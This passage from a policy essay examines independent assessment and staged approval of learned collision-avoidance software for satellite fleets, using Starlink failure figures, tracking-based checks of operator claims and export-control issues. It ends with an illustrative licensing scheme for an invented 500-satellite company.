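So far, learned components have mostly given advice. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) describes AutoCA, a tool for the European Space Agency. Its models, trained on past conjunction warnings, predict how a new warning will develop, and the tool then recommends a manoeuvre to the operator. The developers plan to validate it in shadow operations, where it handles encounters without controlling a satellite. ESA's *CREAM* (2025), which covers the wider project, reports that the prototype still ran on the ground and that tests in orbit were in preparation.

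*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers on spacecraft software that learns by trial and error. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the section on responding to conjunctions covers only three studies. Starlink's record shows that automation can work on a huge scale, but it is only indirect evidence about learned systems.

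That record includes 22 occasions when a satellite didn't reduce a collision risk as intended during the six months, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. SpaceX blames 19 of them on poor or late predictions of the other object's path, and three on an outage of the website that distributes warnings. These are the company's own figures, and they can include only the failures it noticed.

The number of collision-avoidance manoeuvres alone is a poor measure of safety. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) points out that the number rises when an operator enlarges its fleet or lowers the risk threshold that triggers a manoeuvre, and recommends that operators report both fleet size and threshold. De Selding noted in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* (2025) that SpaceX had lowered its threshold while its count was rising.

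Small risks also add up over many manoeuvres. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) quotes Hugh Lewis, a space-sustainability researcher, as saying that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. Those figures imply a 63% chance of at least one collision. Lewis's estimate of the remaining risk may be too high for recent manoeuvres, because it is above SpaceX's current trigger for a manoeuvre. But even at three in ten million, the chance would be 26%. A regulator should therefore limit the risk from the whole fleet as well as from each manoeuvre.

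In late 2025, a Starlink satellite and another operator's satellite were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart. Five hours beforehand, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, the company's tracking system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX doesn't name the other operator, so this is only SpaceX's account.

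### Does the case for outside assessment hold in orbit?

The argument for bringing third-party assessment to satellites rests on four premises:

- A collision harms people other than the operator.
- The operator has a reason to understate the risk.
- The regulator can't check the software itself.
- Competent assessors exist, or someone can train them.

An operator that shares little information or plans its manoeuvres badly can harm others even without a collision, by making their satellites use fuel to avoid its own. Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times in six months to avoid a single Chinese satellite. Outside special agreements, other operators' satellites moved fewer than 20 times to avoid Starlink satellites.

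The operator's incentive to understate risk is less certain. A collision would destroy its own satellite and might spoil the orbits its business needs, and SpaceX chose a trigger for avoidance maneuvers about 300 times stricter than the usual one. But an operator pays for all the fuel and lost service when it maneuvers, and bears only part of the harm from debris. Many warnings disappear if it assumes that its position estimates are very accurate. SpaceX complains that some operators publish unrealistic or overly optimistic error estimates. It competes with some of them, and they may have made honest mistakes, but an outside check would be useful whether or not the errors were deliberate.

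The regulator's ability to check the software depends on whom it employs. Britain's CAA already has its own specialists review applications, and NASA has a team that analyses collision risk. If the regulator lacks expertise, that is a reason to bring in experts, but they could work for the government instead of a private assessor.

The weakest premise in the case for third-party assessment is that there are enough competent assessors. Few people understand both collision risk and the testing of learned systems, and many of those who do probably work for operators. NASA's Starling project shows that a mixed team is possible but slow to assemble. To test automatic coordination between its four Starling satellites and Starlink, NASA brought together its own collision analysts, its software supplier and SpaceX. They began in the summer of 2021 and planned to start the live experiment in January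 2024. NASA has since reported that the test demonstrated a potential way to coordinate such fleets. The team wasn't independent, however, because it included the developers on both sides.

The argument still supports outside assessment of learned systems that steer large satellite fleets. The shortage of assessors limits how soon a regulator could require assessment and how many operators it could cover.

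### What to borrow from frontier AI, and what to add

Assurance levels, which match the depth of an assessment to the risk, are easy to borrow from other safety-critical domains. If a company has three satellites and its staff approve every manoeuvre, a review of its documents may be enough. If it has 500 that manoeuvre without human approval, the assessor should be able to run the system and see which tests it failed.

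Protected access is also useful because, as *Space AI* (2025) notes, precise trajectories, manoeuvre histories and internal models of uncertainty are often proprietary. An assessor could study them on the company's premises, as METR did with OpenAI's records.

Updates should trigger a review, as they should for frontier models. The assessor can test a copy of the satellite's computer on the ground, but also needs proof that the satellite in orbit runs the same software. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) recommends standards for remote attestation, in which a computer sends evidence of what it is running. The article also says that operators can't easily update AI in orbit. That is doubtful for modern fleets, since SpaceX lists software updates among its remedies for a suspected hardware fault.

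Assessors of frontier AI mostly examine what a model can do or might try to do. Even when a satellite's software chooses the right manoeuvre, the manoeuvre can fail because a thruster sticks or the upper atmosphere slows the satellite more than expected. SpaceX suspects hardware faults in all four disposal failures in its report. An assessor therefore needs to inject such faults into the tests and see how the learned system responds.

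One method of training these systems limits the average collision risk and fuel use over many encounters. Lu and colleagues warn that a system trained this way can still exceed the limit in a particular encounter, so the assessor should study the worst results as well as the average.

Two systems can also pass every test separately and fail together. NASA and SpaceX avoid this through an agreement that SpaceX's satellites do all the dodging, while NASA publishes its manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and doesn't change them. Hejduk and colleagues say this works, but that two automatic fleets that both plan at short notice can't get each other's plans in time. Each might dodge towards the other. Even if only one is responsible for dodging, the other might make a routine adjustment at the wrong moment. An assessor therefore needs to test neighbouring systems together, but the company under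 assessment can't grant access to a neighbour's software.

Export controls make it harder to use foreign assessors, who may need a licence to see American satellite designs. AIAA's *Clearing the Path to Mission Authorization* (2025), a position paper from an aerospace engineers' society, explains why Congress tightened these rules. A Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, and the US government investigated whether the satellite's maker had passed on missile technology while helping to find the cause. In 1999 Congress put nearly all satellite products under the rules for exporting weapons, and some commercial technology stayed there until 2013. An assessor investigating a thruster failure might need similar information. A small country that hopes to borrow an assessor from abroad should check the licence requirements early.

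### What outsiders can learn from tracking

A regulator can check some of a satellite operator's claims without the operator's help, because anyone with good enough sensors can watch a satellite move. By contrast, outsiders can see a frontier model's behaviour only if the developer or its users let them.

In *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues used tracking data to check two of SpaceX's claims. They confirmed that the company had spaced its satellites to reduce the risk of collisions within the fleet. But they disputed its claim that this had removed most internal conflicts, having found that most avoidance manoeuvres involved two Starlink satellites. When one satellite dodged an outside object, it moved closer to a neighbour, which then had to move as well, and a single manoeuvre could lead to as many as 41 more.

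Tracking shows that a satellite changed its path, but not why. Starlink satellites often make small daily adjustments to hold their positions, according to Hejduk and colleagues, and an outsider could mistake some of these for collision avoidance. Chen and colleagues also assume that each satellite responds only to its most dangerous encounter. Hejduk and colleagues describe software that checks a new path against many nearby objects, though they accept that a manoeuvre sometimes creates a later problem that requires another manoeuvre. SpaceX's internal logs could show how often this happens.

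The table shows which of an operator's claims tracking can test.

| Claim | Can tracking test it? |
|---|---|
| The operator announces its manoeuvres in advance | Yes, by comparing actual paths with published ones |
| Its position-error estimates are realistic | Yes, given enough measurements in the relevant conditions |
| Its manoeuvres don't create new dangerous encounters | Mostly, if the other objects' paths are well known |
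| The system acts whenever the risk exceeds the agreed level | Partly, because an outsider's risk estimate will differ slightly |
| The learned system chose the manoeuvre, not a person | No |
| The system will cope with an extreme solar storm | Only after one has happened |
| The operator reported all its failed tests | No |

Error estimates are especially suitable for independent testing because the test needs little data. An assessor measures how far each object was from its predicted position in one direction, then divides the square of that distance by the square of the predicted error. If the estimates are right, the results should average about 1. In the earlier example of the invented satellite company, the predicted error in disturbed solar conditions was 150 metres but the true error was 300, so the average would be about 4. With 100 independent measurements, the average would rarely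 fall outside 0.7 to 1.3 by chance if the estimates were right.

An outsider could therefore find a mistake that made collisions about 100 times more likely, even if no collision had occurred. The measurements would have to come from several periods of disturbed conditions, because errors during one solar storm tend to have the same cause. SpaceX has encouraged regulators to evaluate the quality of the trajectory data that operators supply.

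The organisation that does the tracking should be independent too. SpaceX's Stargaze system uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras satellites use to work out which way they are pointing, and makes about 30 million detections a day. It could be very useful to a regulator, but SpaceX would be supplying evidence about itself and its rivals. D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Space Safety and Sustainability, Part II*, warn against tying traffic coordination to one operator's platform and want a neutral public system. According to Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, the US Commerce Department is building one, and its 70 pilot users in August had more than 11,345 satellites between them.

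### Objections to assessing the software first

AIAA wants a presumption of approval, with applications approved automatically if the regulator misses a deadline. It also wants companies to self-certify that they are following their plans, arguing that companies understand their operations better than regulators do. The proposal covers activities without a clear regulator, such as private space stations and satellite servicing, but the same reasoning could apply to new steering software.

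SpaceX says its satellite might not have avoided a 60-metre pass in time if a human had needed to approve the manoeuvre. That is a good reason not to require approval for each manoeuvre, but an assessor can examine the system months before it has to make one. Deadlines for the assessment are reasonable, but automatically approving a whole fleet when a deadline passes would reward a company for sending more paperwork than the regulator can read. The company could instead get permission for a small part of its fleet.

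Another option is to let operators take the risk and pay for any damage. But for damage in orbit, the Liability Convention makes a country pay only if someone was at fault. Graham and colleagues point out that the convention doesn't directly address AI, so it is unclear how to establish fault and causation. Without an accepted standard for testing learned systems, it would be hard to show that an operator had been careless. Insurance may not cover the damage either, since National Law Review reports that insurers are limiting or excluding cover in low orbit. Assessments would give courts and insurers evidence they could use.

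A more serious objection is that operators need shared rules before anyone certifies their software. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports SpaceX's figures that Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026 and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths. In six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. If SpaceX's account of its 22 failures is right, better information about other objects would have prevented more of them than better steering software.

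D'Amico and colleagues would make every American satellite licence conditional on the operator sharing predicted paths, error estimates, planned manoeuvres and working contact details. They also favour using AI to plan manoeuvres. In Europe, 21 civilian and 14 military operators have agreed on shared requirements for space traffic, according to The Brussels Times' *Civilian, military operators unite in EU space traffic management milestone* (2026). But ESA says that rules of the road and the technology to carry them out depend on each other.

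If a regulator can make only one reform, it should require data sharing. It can still begin assessing software before the rules are complete, because testing whether a system underestimates its position errors doesn't require a right-of-way rule.

Government assessment avoids several of these difficulties. There are few large fleets, governments already employ collision analysts, and government staff can more easily access classified tracking data and export-controlled designs. A government team with some outside machine-learning specialists seems more practical than a market of competing assessors, as long as its agency doesn't also promote the industry.

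### An illustration: approving the invented company in stages

Suppose the invented company, which has 500 satellites, has a regulator that can set licence conditions and use independent tracking data. The following arrangement is an illustration, not an existing law or proposal.

The company may declare routine matters itself, including its contact details, the risk level at which its satellites move, its hourly publication of their paths, and its forecast of manoeuvres and fuel use. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space-safety association, told Pultarova that regulators should require manoeuvre forecasts before granting applications. Tracking would later show whether the company's forecast of 16,000 manoeuvres a year was realistic.

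The regulator chooses the assessor and pays it from a fee charged to the company. The company may object to a conflict of interest, but it can't veto the choice. The assessor tests the learned system and its guard in a separate simulator, with realistic position errors, thruster faults and neighbouring satellites that also manoeuvre automatically. Neighbouring operators may submit difficult encounters for these tests, but they have no say in the verdict.

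If the system passes, the regulator approves it in stages:

| Stage | What the system may do | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | Recommend manoeuvres for all 500 satellites, while analysts decide | How the system handles about 8,000 real encounters |
| Next six months | Steer 50 satellites when warnings arrive at least 24 hours ahead | Whether about 800 real manoeuvres match the published plans |
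| After that | Steer the whole fleet within agreed limits | Whether the claims remain true as conditions change |

If the system made no dangerous recommendations in the first stage, that would rule out a failure rate above about one in 2,700 at 95% confidence. This is well short of the one in 10,000 the regulator wanted, so the assessor's harder tests would still matter. The 50 satellites in the second stage would make too few manoeuvres to reveal rare failures, but they would show whether the system and the hardware work together.

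The agreed limits should tighten when information gets worse. Oktenli suggests approving small, low-risk manoeuvres in advance and giving software less freedom when data are old or another satellite's intentions are unclear. In those conditions, the invented company's system could make only the manoeuvres on a short approved list, and analysts would decide on any others. The company would need to show that it had enough analysts to handle a solar storm.

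The updates that reopen an assessment, such as retraining, would also reopen part of the approval. The assessor would have two weeks to run a new set of tests, and the satellites would keep using the previous version until the new one passed. The assessor would also run new tests if another automatic fleet arrived in nearby orbits. Tracking could also reopen the approval if it revealed an unannounced manoeuvre or position errors well above the company's estimates.

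The regulator also needs a safe way to suspend the AI. An aircraft can be grounded, but a satellite that stops manoeuvring stays in orbit, where it can still collide with other objects. The company would therefore have to keep a conventional avoidance system ready on every satellite and show once a year that it could switch the whole fleet to it.
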